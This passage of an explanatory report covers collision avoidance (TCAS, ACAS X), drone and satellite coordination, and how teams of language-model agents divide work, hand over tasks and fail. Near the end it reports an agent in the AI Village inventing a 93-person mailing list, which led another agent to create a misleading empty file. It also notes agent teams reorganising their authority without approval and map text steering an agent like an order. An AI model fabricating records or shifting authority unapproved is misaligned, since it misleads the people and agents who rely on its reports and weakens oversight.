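A reversal could still have helped. If the units had swapped their advisories, the Boeing would have climbed away from the descending Tupolev. But only the Tupolev's unit could start a reversal, because the Tupolev had the lower Mode S address. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, 2006) explains that version 7.0 always assumed the pilot of its own aircraft would comply. The unit therefore kept calculating what would happen if the Tupolev climbed, and because that climb still looked sufficient, it did not reverse the advisory.

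A second obstacle was that Version 7.0 would not reverse an advisory while two converging aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in height, and these two were descending at almost the same height. The designers had allowed for one aircraft moving unexpectedly, but the reversal did not work when both aircraft climbed or both descended.

### Which order a pilot obeys

In January 2001, before Überlingen, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend instead of an advisory to climb. EUROCONTROL (2002), the European organisation for air navigation safety, was already preparing a bulletin about such encounters when the Überlingen collision happened.

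In one case, a controller ordered a Boeing 737 to descend while TCAS was advising it to climb. The crew of an oncoming ATR 72 correctly followed their own advisory to descend. When the 737 descended too, the ATR's unit advised a steeper descent, which brought the ATR into conflict with a third aircraft 2,000 feet below. According to the bulletin, the 737 and the ATR would have passed 600 feet apart if both crews had followed TCAS.

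The bulletin argued for following the advisory partly because TCAS has better information. Its height measurements were at least four times as precise as a controller's and were updated every second instead of every four to ten. During a sudden manoeuvre, the height on a controller's screen could be wrong by 500 feet. Better data alone would not justify following TCAS, since a controller may know about other traffic or a planned route. The stronger reason is that the other crew are probably already flying the complementary manoeuvre, which the controller's order does not take into account.

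Pilots may also ignore an advisory because they think they can see the other aircraft well enough to avoid it. The crew of a Boeing 747 did this when they were advised to climb but descended towards a DC-10, whose crew were following their own advisory to descend. The 747 passed an estimated 10 metres below the DC-10, after a last-second manoeuvre that injured passengers and flight attendants.

The rule is now much clearer. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) tells pilots to always follow the advisory, even when it contradicts air traffic control. Controllers must stop giving separation instructions to an aircraft once they know its crew are responding to an advisory. Knowing this still depends on a busy crew reporting it and the controller hearing the report, as the Boeing's crew found.

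Version 7.1 of the software also changed the reversal logic. The unit now checks whether its own aircraft is following the advisory. If a pilot descends after an advisory to climb, the unit uses the actual descent in its calculations instead of assuming a climb. Version 7.1 can also reverse advisories when the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically.

Zeitlin and colleagues reported 12 known incidents in which a reversal came too late or not at all. Two had happened at one large European airline in 14 months, during about 423,000 hours of flight, or 4.7 events per million hours. The researchers estimated that 0.46% of such events would end in a collision. With 12.5 million flight hours a year in Europe, this implies

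$$4.7\times10^{-6}\times0.0046\times12.5\times10^{6}\approx0.27$$

collisions a year, or about one every four years.

This estimate rests on only two events, so the 95% range for the event rate alone runs from about one collision a year to one every 30 years. But even at the lower rate, the problem was serious, and monitoring programmes found these events everywhere they checked.

In simulations of the encounters the change was meant to fix, near collisions fell 46% when one crew responded promptly and the other did not, but only about 10% when crews responded slowly. The reduction was also smaller at low altitude, where advisories come only 15 to 20 seconds before the aircraft are closest and the unit has little time to detect that a pilot is not complying.

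Whether pilots follow advisories affects the risk of a near collision much more than which version of the collision-avoidance system they have. In one simulation of European traffic, version 7.0 cut that risk to 2.0% of its original level when both crews followed their advisories and to 23.1% when only one did. Version 7.1 lowered the second figure to 20.2% and left the first unchanged. Radar recordings around Boston showed that most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly, and a substantial number went the wrong way.

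The new logic can also cause collisions that the old one would have prevented. The researchers estimated that the old version would be slightly safer if pilots followed more than about 99% of advisories, which looked unrealistic given the Boston data. At lower rates, the risk from keeping the old version was about seven times the risk from upgrading. Europe required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015.

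Version 7.1 also replaced the confusing advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old advisory always meant that the pilot should climb or descend less steeply, but some pilots did the opposite.

### Computing the advice in advance

TCAS II consists of many if-then rules, and engineers find it hard to predict how changing one rule will affect the rest. The system also produces many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace. The FAA therefore began supporting a successor, ACAS X, around 2010. Its designers specify which outcomes they want to avoid and how bad each one is, and a computer works out the best advice for each situation.

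An encounter between two aircraft can be modelled as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends, with some randomness, on the present situation and the chosen action. In the version for vertical advice that Katz and colleagues describe, a situation consists of the height difference, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. In the model, the other aircraft can accelerate at random and the pilot can respond after a random delay.

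Each outcome has a cost. A collision has a very large one, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one. The total expected cost $C$ of choosing advisory $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$C(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}C(s',a').$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that situation $s'$ comes next, and the last term is the cost of making the best choice from there. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the collision situations are already known, then works backwards one step at a time and stores the results in a table.

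Suppose, with invented figures, that a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory has a penalty of 10. If the chance of a collision is 0.05% after waiting and 0.01% after an immediate advisory, the expected penalty is 5 for waiting and 10 + 1 = 11 for the advisory, so the system issues no advisory. A few seconds later, the chances might be 2% and 0.1%. The expected penalties are then 200 for waiting and 10 + 10 = 20 for the advisory, so the system issues one.

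The calculation can lead the system to delay its advice when two aircraft in level flight are at nearly the same height, because a few more seconds can show which will end up higher. It also leads the system to give no advice if a collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent would prevent it.

During a flight, the unit only has to look up penalties in the table. Because its measurements are uncertain, it looks up each action's penalty in several possible situations and weights it by the probability of that situation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the other aircraft will pass below and a 40% chance that it will pass above. If climbing has a penalty of 5 in the first case and 100 in the second, its expected penalty is 43. If those two penalties are reversed for descending, its expected penalty is 62. Waiting would be best if its penalty were 30 in both cases.

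Updating the system means loading a new table, but choosing the penalties still takes judgement. A higher penalty for alerts gives pilots fewer distractions but less protection. The designers spent 15 months adjusting the system and testing each version with proofs and simulations, which a later section covers.

ACAS X has to work alongside TCAS II for many years, so it uses the same messages and the same tie-break by address. When a "do not climb" message arrives, an ACAS X unit adds a very large penalty to every climb advisory. It then selects the advisory with the lowest penalty, which is compatible with the other aircraft's choice. The older unit needs no information about how the newer one made its decision.

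ACAS X needed further changes for drones because many cannot climb or descend quickly. The drone versions can also advise turns, and the messages become "do not turn left" or "do not turn right". The correct pair of turns depends on how the aircraft are approaching each other, so the designers of the version for large drones computed a second table just for choosing the message.

Three aircraft are harder to coordinate than two because, if each can only climb or descend, at least two must go the same way, and opposite directions can't separate every pair. One may have to stay level. ACAS X rates each possible action separately against each nearby aircraft, then chooses the action whose worst rating is least bad. Airliners rarely encounter several aircraft at once, but drones that work as a team could do so often.

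As of October 2025, regulators still required TCAS II on large aircraft. Its intended replacement, ACAS Xa, had published standards and a route to approval in the United States, and had completed a nine-month trial on normal flights across the country. Katz and colleagues describe ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, as still to come. They cite the January 2025 collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington as evidence that it is needed.

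TCAS II worked as designed in that accident, but it gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where a sudden descent would be dangerous. A helicopter dropping water on a fire flies far below that height, so TCAS II would offer little help in the valley.

### Agreeing on routes before take-off

Drones can avoid many encounters if their operators compare flight plans before flying. ASTM F3548, a 2021 industry standard, describes how the companies that provide traffic services to drone operators can compare these plans. Each plan consists of blocks of airspace with a start and end time. If no two plans occupy the same block at the same time, the drones should never come close enough to need an avoidance manoeuvre.

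The companies use a shared index that lists which companies have plans in an area, and they request the details directly from one another instead of sending every plan to a central controller. Two companies could both check the valley, find it empty and file overlapping plans, just as two drones could both announce "east" at the same time.

The index prevents this by requiring companies to prove that their information is up to date. Each plan has a version code, and a company filing a new plan must supply the current codes for all the plans it might conflict with. The order of filing breaks ties, because whichever company files second will lack the code for the first one's new plan. The index rejects the second company's request, and that company has to fetch the missing plan and check again.

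A plan with higher priority can displace others, and the standard lets regulators decide whether plans of equal priority may overlap. European rules for designated drone airspace, called U-space, have applied since January 2023. They require authorisation for each flight, give priority to special operations such as firefighting, and handle requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. The fire service could therefore get the valley even if a delivery company had booked it first. First-come, first-served is a simple rule for ordinary users, but it can reward companies that reserve large amounts of airspace early.

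The United States has relied more on approvals for particular operations. Its rules for small drones require the pilot to give way to all other aircraft and normally to keep the drone in sight. In 2024, regulators authorised the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to share airspace near Dallas by coordinating their flight plans. The regulators' August 2025 proposal for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight included coordinating plans through approved service providers.

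Plan coordination needs a working network before take-off, and it assumes that each drone stays inside its blocks. Wind or a fault can take a drone outside them, so the standard also requires companies to monitor flights and notify others when a drone strays. These rules don't cover aircraft whose operators file no plan. The helicopter may change course as the fire moves, and the hobbyist has told nobody about his drone, so the survey drones still need an avoidance system in the air.

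### When operators share no protocol

Satellite operators often have days to prevent a collision, but they have no mandatory equivalent of TCAS II. In September 2019, the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a SpaceX Starlink satellite. The estimated chance of a collision had risen above 1 in 1,000, ten times the level at which the agency normally acts.

The two operators had exchanged emails while the risk still looked low, and SpaceX had no plan to move its satellite. SpaceX later said that a fault in its paging system had kept staff from seeing messages about the higher risk estimate. The agency moved its own satellite without hearing from SpaceX again. This was safe as long as SpaceX did nothing, but if both operators had moved their satellites without telling each other, they could have put them on a new collision course.

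Satellite operators also have conflicting interests. It makes no difference whether drone A or drone B goes east if the air is clear, but moving a satellite uses fuel and can interrupt its work, so each operator would prefer the other to move. Even with extra time and a reliable message link, someone has to decide which operator accepts the fuel use and possible interruption.

NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that Starlink satellites would move out of the way and NASA would generally keep its spacecraft on course, so that the two would not manoeuvre into each other. Fixed roles like these need little communication during an emergency, but they depend on the Starlink satellites being able to move and on NASA's spacecraft staying on course. The agreement does not bind other operators.

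The fire service has no agreement with the hobbyist, but its drones can still try to avoid his, just as TCAS II can advise a crew about an aircraft that has a transponder but no TCAS. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it and about 62 when both have it and their crews follow the advice. Those figures come from simulations of crewed aircraft and do not apply to small drones, but they are a good reason for the survey drones to give the hobbyist's drone much more room than they give one another.

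## Dividing authority and handing over work

Avoidance rules keep drones apart in the last few seconds before a possible collision. Long before that, the system needs a way to decide which drone surveys which stretch of the fire, who may change the plan, and who takes over drone B's stretch when its battery runs low. In the valley, the planning agent decides, so it is an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others and combines their results. The fire service could instead organise the drones as a hierarchy, as peers that negotiate, or as users of a shared record.

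### Four ways to organise a team

| Arrangement | Who decides | If a member stops | If a link fails | How delay grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | One agent assigns all the work | A lost worker leaves one gap, but a lost orchestrator halts all new assignments | One worker loses contact | In proportion to the number of workers |
| Hierarchy | Each leader decides for its own group | A lost leader strands its group | A whole group may lose contact | Slowly, with the number of levels |
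| Peers | Members bid or vote | The others share out its work | The team may split and make conflicting decisions | Steeply, because everyone messages everyone |
| Shared record | Each agent claims work by writing an entry | Its claims block others until they expire | The agent works from an old copy | Little, unless many agents want the same entry |

Suppose each agent handles one message at a time and takes two seconds per message. An orchestrator can process reports from three drones in 6 seconds, but needs 200 seconds for 100 drones. A hierarchy in which ten leaders each oversee ten drones takes about 40 seconds: 20 for the leaders, working in parallel, and 20 for the top agent to process their reports. If 100 peers all message one another, each has to read 99 messages, which takes 198 seconds per round, and a negotiation may need several rounds. With a shared record, a drone usually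 needs only one lookup, but if all 100 drones need the same charging pad, the last one waits for the other 99.

The hierarchy is faster partly because most agents never communicate directly. This also means that two drones flying 100 metres apart in different groups can warn each other only through the top agent.

Peers could hold an auction. Each drone bids the battery charge it would need to cover a vacant stretch, and the lowest bid wins. If smoke blocks C's radio, A and B might award the stretch to A while C, which has received no other bids, awards it to itself. Requiring a majority for each award prevents this. A and B can decide because they are two of the three drones, but C has to wait, even if it is best placed.

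Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, recommends starting with an orchestrator because it suits the widest range of problems. Anthropic uses one in its own research tool, where a lead agent plans the work and creates other agents to search in parallel. The guide's main warning is that important details often disappear after several handoffs through the orchestrator. If drone A spots the helicopter off its usual track, for example, the orchestrator has to recognise that this matters to B and C and pass it on.

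The guide recommends a shared record where a single point of failure is unacceptable, since the other agents keep working if one stops. But the record itself can fail. The fire service could keep several copies, and would then need a way to decide which is current. Agents can also keep reacting to one another's entries without making progress, so the guide advises setting a time limit or another explicit stopping rule.

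Some teams of agents organise themselves. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which a team received only messaging tools. On tasks that involved writing computer-checked mathematics, about a dozen agents became leaders between the original lead and the rest. On a different task, the same model kept a flat structure. Reorganising in this way may be efficient, but in a safety-critical system it would mean authority had moved without anyone approving the change.

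### A controlled comparison

Comparisons between teams and single agents are often unfair because the team gets more computing power. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave teams and single agents the same prompts, tools and computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

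The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated as peers, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator plus some messages between peers. The study did not include multi-level hierarchies or teams that relied on a shared record. The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

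| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The results ranged from a relative gain of 80.8% for centralised teams on financial analysis to a loss of 70.0% for independent agents on crafting. Decentralised teams did best on web research, at 35%, and on office tasks, at 66%. On average, teams performed almost exactly as well as single agents.

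How well the task divides explains much of this. In the financial task, one agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. In the crafting task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three steps. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work. Surveying a fire's edge divides well, like the financial task, but flying one drone along its stretch of the edge does not.

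Teams also took longer. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, while centralised and decentralised teams needed about 27 and hybrid teams 44. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns $T$ to the number of agents $n$:

$$T=2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

By this formula, doubling a team's size roughly triples the number of turns. Ten agents would need about 157 turns, though that figure is extrapolated from much smaller teams. Elapsed time would grow more slowly than turns where agents work in parallel, but no team of this kind could negotiate how to avoid a collision four seconds away.

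The study used the text the agents produced to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this measure, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. However, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The amplification figures also did not help to predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams. They suggest that an orchestrator which checks its workers' results catches some mistakes, but they are a poor basis for estimating risk. A later section covers how errors spread.

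The best-supported finding is that teams add little once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This held in 94% of model-task combinations on the two benchmarks the researchers added later, though each combination used only 20 tasks. Decentralised teams still did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time, so the 45% figure is not a strict limit.

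### Newer results and stronger models

With the same computing budget, a single agent can do better than a team by answering the same question several times and taking the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies with this in mind. In one of them, a simple vote among five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a debate among agents and 67.0% for a single attempt. Across the nine studies, teams averaged 4.2 percentage points below single-agent baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget.

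*PACE* also gives a reason to expect this. If every agent starts with the same information, their messages cannot add any, although the extra computing may still help. Drones can learn from each other's messages because each one sees a different part of the fire.

But agents with different information often fail to combine it. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided puzzles between two copies of the same model, so that neither had enough information to find the answer alone, and compared the pair's score with that of one copy that had the whole puzzle. The weakest of the 11 models lost about half their score by working in pairs. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the best lost some. Unsuccessful pairs tended to invent facts, fail to ask each other for missing information, or accept an answer without rechecking it. Instructions aimed at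 these habits recovered about 38% of the loss.

When a stronger model is paired with a weaker one, the pair performs closer to the level of two strong models than to that of two weak ones, but does not match the strong pair. On a scale from 0 to 1, two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93, two copies of the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, and pairs with one of each scored between 0.71 and 0.76. If the helicopter company's agent is much weaker than the fire service's, the fire service's agent may make up much of the difference but not all of it.

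Stronger models therefore coordinate better, but they also do more on their own, so a team has less to add. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably exceed the 45% threshold on many of the same tasks, so teams may now be useful mainly for harder work or work that has to happen in several places at once. With more capable planning agents, the survey may need fewer than three of them, but it will still need three drones.

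The best size for a team is also uncertain. In Kim and colleagues' tests, one Google model did best with seven agents, while centralised teams of a stronger one gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight agents processed the least text per agent, but this figure doesn't measure how well the teams did their tasks. *Avalon-M1* mentions a commercial system, Kimi, that divides tasks among up to 300 agents.

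Small reported gains may also be due to chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) tested two ways for agents to share information on customer-service tasks and found no detectable benefit. Configurations that should have performed equally differed by −3 to +18 percentage points, so a five-point improvement in a single test is weak evidence of a real gain.

### Handing over a task

A handoff passes a task, information or authority from one agent or person to another. Suppose drone B's battery is low and the planning agent reassigns B's stretch of the north ridge to drone C. A free-text handoff might read, "Take over the north ridge from B, stay low, the helicopter may be back soon." A language-model agent might guess how low and how soon, whereas a person would probably ask.

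A fixed schema replaces the sentence with named fields: the boundaries of the area, the height with its unit and reference level, the start and end times, the helicopter's last known position and when it was there, and who may cancel the task. Ordinary code checks these fields before C receives them. If one is empty, the code blocks the handoff and the task stops. A drone already in the air holds its position or lands until someone supplies the missing value.

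A schema can require an agent to complete a form, but it can't ensure that the entries are true. A language model that has to enter the helicopter's position may invent one if it doesn't know the real one. The form should therefore accept "unknown" as an answer and treat it like an empty field. The receiver can also repeat the key values back, as pilots do with a controller's instructions, so the sender can notice mistakes.

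Many real formats lie between the two. *Async multi-agent orchestration* (Chen, 2026) provides example code for teams of Claude agents. Every message must have a recipient and some content, but the content is free text. The sender learns whether the message reached an inbox, but not whether the recipient understood it. The lead agent can see whether each helper is active, idle, done or crashed. However, the code marks a helper as "done" even if it runs out of turns or the lead cancels it. That is reasonable in a short demonstration, but in the valley "done" would have to mean that a drone had surveyed its stretch.

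Handing over authority is harder than handing over information because exactly one agent should hold authority at a time. If the planning agent gives up control of C before the operator accepts it, nobody is in control. If the planning agent waits for a confirmation that gets lost, both may believe they are in control. One solution is to make authority expire. For example, the planning agent controls C until 14:05 and may not extend that time once it has offered control to the operator, whose authority begins at 14:06. C holds its position for the minute in between. This works only if the planning agent's and operator's clocks agree to within a minute and C can hover safely for that long.

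### How teams of language models fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known classification of these failures. Six experts read more than 150 records of agents at work, without a preset list of categories. Three of them then labelled some of the records separately and refined the definitions until they largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

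OpenAI's o1, a language model, then labelled over 1,600 records from seven systems. It matched the experts on 94% of labels, but that figure is inflated because most of the 14 failure types are absent from any one record, so "absent" is usually the right label. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. The labelled failures fell into three categories.

| Category | Share of failures | Common examples |
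|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps, not recognising when to stop, departing from the task |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly or incompletely, stopping too early |

The failure rates of 41% to 87% in this work come from open-source multi-agent systems attempting benchmark tasks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites the work for the claim that such systems fail at these rates in production, mostly because of poor coordination. But many of the failures could happen to an agent working alone, which can also repeat steps, ignore its instructions or act against its own reasoning.

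Better handoffs would most directly help with four of the failure types: withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, not asking for clarification, and restarting a conversation without its history. Together these make up about 12% of the labels, but the percentages don't reflect how serious each failure is. For example, leaving the helicopter's position out of one message could matter more than a hundred repeated steps.

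### Contracts between components

An interface contract records what a component assumes and what it guarantees. Engineers can often find a mismatch between two components by comparing their contracts before running either one. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) defines such contracts mathematically.

Let a behaviour be a complete history of what happens in the system, including every message and movement. A contract is a pair $(A,G)$. The set $A$ contains the behaviours in which the component's surroundings do what it assumes, and $G$ contains those in which the component does what it guarantees. If $M$ is the set of behaviours that the component allows, it meets its contract when

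$$M\cap A\subseteq G.$$

A component's guarantee applies only when its assumption is true. If a drone's contract guarantees that it will hold its height in winds of up to 12 metres a second, drifting in a wind of 20 does not break the contract.

Now suppose component 1 sends messages to component 2, and $E$ is the set of behaviours that their surroundings allow. Two components that meet their contracts work together if

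$$E\subseteq A_1\quad\text{and}\quad E\cap G_1\subseteq A_2.$$

The surroundings must satisfy the first component's assumption, and the surroundings and the first component's guarantee must together satisfy the second component's assumption. Then any behaviour that the surroundings and both components allow lies in $A_1$, so component 1 keeps its guarantee and the behaviour lies in $G_1$. The behaviour therefore also lies in $A_2$, so component 2 keeps its guarantee too.

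In the valley, the survey drones must stay between 30 and 120 metres above the ground, and the helicopter sometimes crosses their area at about 300 metres. The planning agent works in feet and sends drone A a height of "300", meaning 300 feet (91 metres). If A reads the number as metres, it climbs to the helicopter's height.

An engineer can find the mistake before the flight by comparing the contracts. The planning agent guarantees a height between 98 and 394 feet, while the drone assumes a height between 30 and 120 metres. A message in feet is not in $A_2$, so the second condition fails. The engineer can fix this by putting a converter between them that assumes feet and guarantees metres. Each neighbouring pair then satisfies the conditions, and a height of 300 feet reaches the drone as 91.44 metres.

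A contract without units would be much weaker. The drone would reject 300 because it is above 120, but it would accept 110. If the planning agent sent 110 as a height in feet, about 34 metres, the drone would fly at 110 metres, perhaps in C's height band.

For a language-model agent, the harness (the ordinary code around the model) has to provide the guarantee by blocking any message with a missing unit or a height outside the range. The harness would still pass "110 metres" if the model had calculated the height in feet and labelled it as metres. Catching that error requires a second source of information, such as the height the camera needs for the survey.

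Contracts need more care when two components depend on each other. The planning agent needs correct position reports from the drone, and the drone needs correct routes from the planning agent. If each guarantees to behave correctly only while the other does, both can fail at the same time without either breaking its contract. Engineers avoid this by requiring each component to behave correctly at the first step and to continue for one step longer than the other has, so that neither can be the first to fail.

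The same test would have revealed the head-on collision between A and B, but only if someone had written down what A's avoidance software assumes. It assumes that whatever is ahead will hold its course, which B does not guarantee.

### Borrowed authority

The fire service delegates authority to the planning agent to command the drones. Each time an agent passes authority on, the permissions should narrow or stay the same. The operator may command all three drones anywhere in the valley. The planning agent may send them routes between 30 and 120 metres until 15:00. If it asks a mapping agent to take closer pictures, that agent might receive control of drone C alone, over one stretch, for ten minutes.

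Software can enforce this. Birgisson and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a digital permit to which any holder can add restrictions but from which nobody can remove them. Each new restriction $r$ changes the permit's signature $s$:

$$s_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{MAC}(s_{\text{old}},r)$$

Here MAC is a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The holder passes on only the new signature. The drone has the original secret key, so it can recompute the signature from the listed restrictions and detect whether someone has deleted one. Narrow permits still do not solve the problem from the first section, where two harmless permissions combine to allow something forbidden.

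A permission can also become unsafe between the time an agent receives it and the time the agent uses it. If the operator approves a route at 14:00 and the helicopter moves into that airspace at 14:03, a drone that enters at 14:05 risks a collision even though its permit is still valid. The drone needs to check the current map just before it enters. It should reserve the airspace in the same step, because otherwise another aircraft could enter between the check and the drone's entry. If the drone cannot reach the map, it should stay out of the airspace.

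One agent can also get another to misuse the permissions it holds. Norman Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also tell the compiler where to save debugging output. One user, who had no right to change the billing file in that directory, gave its name as the destination, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

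In the valley, the mapping agent might write in a shared record that B should fly to the lake at once. The mapping agent has no authority over B. If the planning agent follows the suggestion, however, a check of the planning agent's permissions finds nothing wrong. A safer check would use the permissions of both agents and allow only what each of them may do:

$$P_{\text{allowed}}=P_{\text{requester}}\cap P_{\text{planner}}$$

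This requires software to track who asked for each action, which is difficult with a language model. Its instructions and the material it reads both arrive as text, so a sentence in a map note can influence it as much as an order from the operator. A cautious design would reduce the agent's permissions after it reads text from a less trusted source. The agent would then do less useful work, since nearly everything it reads comes from sources other than the operator.

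### Putting fixed checks between agents and actions

Two designs from 2026 let learned components propose actions but require ordinary, predictable code to approve them. Both resemble the older Simplex architecture, which a later section explains.

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system their company, MSBAI, built for engineering and operations. Its agents plan the work, choose actions and carry them out. They exchange records that state each value's type, unit and source, so a height in feet could not be mistaken for one in metres. A rules engine checks every consequential action against fixed limits and can block it, switch to a fallback or ask a person. A trusted physics program or collision-avoidance algorithm then confirms the action. Language models turn people's requests into records and help people review evidence, but do not make the final decisions.

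The strongest evidence that the rules matter comes from preparing aircraft simulations. The researchers scored how well the system's computer-generated grids covered the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's surface. On 312 aircraft surfaces, turning off the rules lowered the score from 98% to 85%. Turning off either of two learned components lowered it more, by 23 and 18 percentage points. The test used an older version of the grid software and measured simulation quality, not accident prevention.

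A simulation of aircraft teams shows a limitation of the approach. One round of further training raised the share of missions that succeeded from 56.1% to 69.5%, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. The rules checked whether a tactic had enough aircraft and radio contact, but did not require the aircraft to stay apart. Separation was one of several factors the controller weighed, so it could accept a higher risk of collision in return for other benefits. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separation should become a fixed, independently checked limit.

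Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, apply fixed checks to a shared record. Any planning module may write a proposal in the record, but only a checking program can turn it into a commitment. The program tests whether earlier tasks are complete, whether the robot has the right equipment, and whether another robot has already reserved the workstation, among other things. It also requires enough energy:

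$$E_{\text{travel}}+E_{\text{task}}+E_{\text{reserve}}\leq E_{\text{left}}$$

A drone with 60% of its battery left cannot take a job that needs 20% for the journey, 25% for the survey and 20% in reserve. If a proposal passes every test, the program updates the whole record in one step, so no robot can act on a half-finished change. When something goes wrong, the system replans only the tasks that depend on the affected one.

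Tang and colleagues simulated a factory with 12 robots and 72 tasks. Over five runs, the robots finished every task without an invalid commitment. Two other methods averaged about 200 and 133 invalid commitments per run. On simulated construction sites, the full system completed about 90% of the tasks. Without the checker, it averaged 27 invalid commitments per run on the medium-sized site.

The program blocks the kinds of violation that the researchers count, so the counts of zero are less impressive than they look. Their proof has the form of an assume-guarantee contract. If the record is accurate or errs on the side of caution, every approved change respects the listed constraints. The researchers did not test the assumption about the record with drifting position estimates, false detections or poor radio links, and they report no trial in which a language model made the proposals.

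Total checking time rose with mission size, from about 1 second per simulated mission with 76 tasks to about 150 seconds with 330. A three-drone mission would be far smaller than that, but a large fleet's might not be.

Tang and colleagues leave moment-to-moment collision avoidance to other software. Their checker could have kept drones A and B apart only if the record had listed the airspace the drones shared as something only one of them could reserve at a time. Without that entry, the checker would have approved both routes, and it would never have reviewed the sidestep that followed.

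## Errors that spread and redundant agents that fail alike

A checking program like the one Tang and colleagues built compares each proposal with a shared record, so one false entry can lead it to approve a bad plan. Suppose drone A photographs the valley through smoke. Its neural network misses a helicopter, and A writes "no aircraft in the valley, 14:02" in the record. The planning agent reads this and sends B and C through the helicopter's airspace. The agent that reviews every plan reads the same entry and agrees. All three agents' support for the plan now comes from one bad photograph.

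The error spread because A passed on its conclusion without mentioning the smoke, so the planning agent received the same text it would have received on a clear day.

### How many mistakes later agents catch

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured how often agents correct a mistake made earlier in a chain. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed both answers and gave the final one. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled these roles in eight combinations, each tested on 673 programming, logic and school-exam questions. Barrak recorded every agent's answer, which showed where each wrong result started.

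The planner was wrong in 901 of 5,384 runs, or about 17%. Its error rate ranged from under 1% for Gemini on programming to 40% for GPT-4o on exam questions. Most of the final mistakes began with the planner, since executors and critics rarely made a correct answer wrong. The chains still ended with roughly 690 wrong answers, so the executors and critics reduced the number of mistakes by only about a quarter. Barrak gives repair rates of 1.3% to 10%, but these appear to be shares of all exam questions, not of the mistakes, so they understate how much the later agents corrected.

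Review by the same model gave mixed results. When GPT-4o filled all three roles, the chain got 28.6% of the logic questions wrong, the same as GPT-4o's error rate as a planner. On exam questions, the same chain cut the error rate from about 40% to 23%. Putting Claude and Gemini after GPT-4o reduced the error rate on logic questions to 19.4%, but Gemini got only 15.6% wrong when it worked alone. Gemini may have done worse in the chain because it saw the weaker models' answers, although a difference of 11 questions in 283 could be chance.

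These chains used structured handoffs, and most performed worse without them. Current models would make fewer mistakes on such questions. The critic was also at a disadvantage because it could only reason again about the same text. A critic in the valley could compare the plan with the helicopter's radio signal.

### A mailing list that never existed

The AI Village is a public experiment in which language-model agents pursue open-ended goals. Each has its own computer, and they share a group chat. AI Digest runs the experiment, and its *Season 2 Recap* describes how the agents tried in 2025 to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

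During the preparations, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, and Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file. The file was empty, but its name, "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", included the story's title and the number of contacts. An agent that found it could easily conclude that the contacts had existed and been lost.

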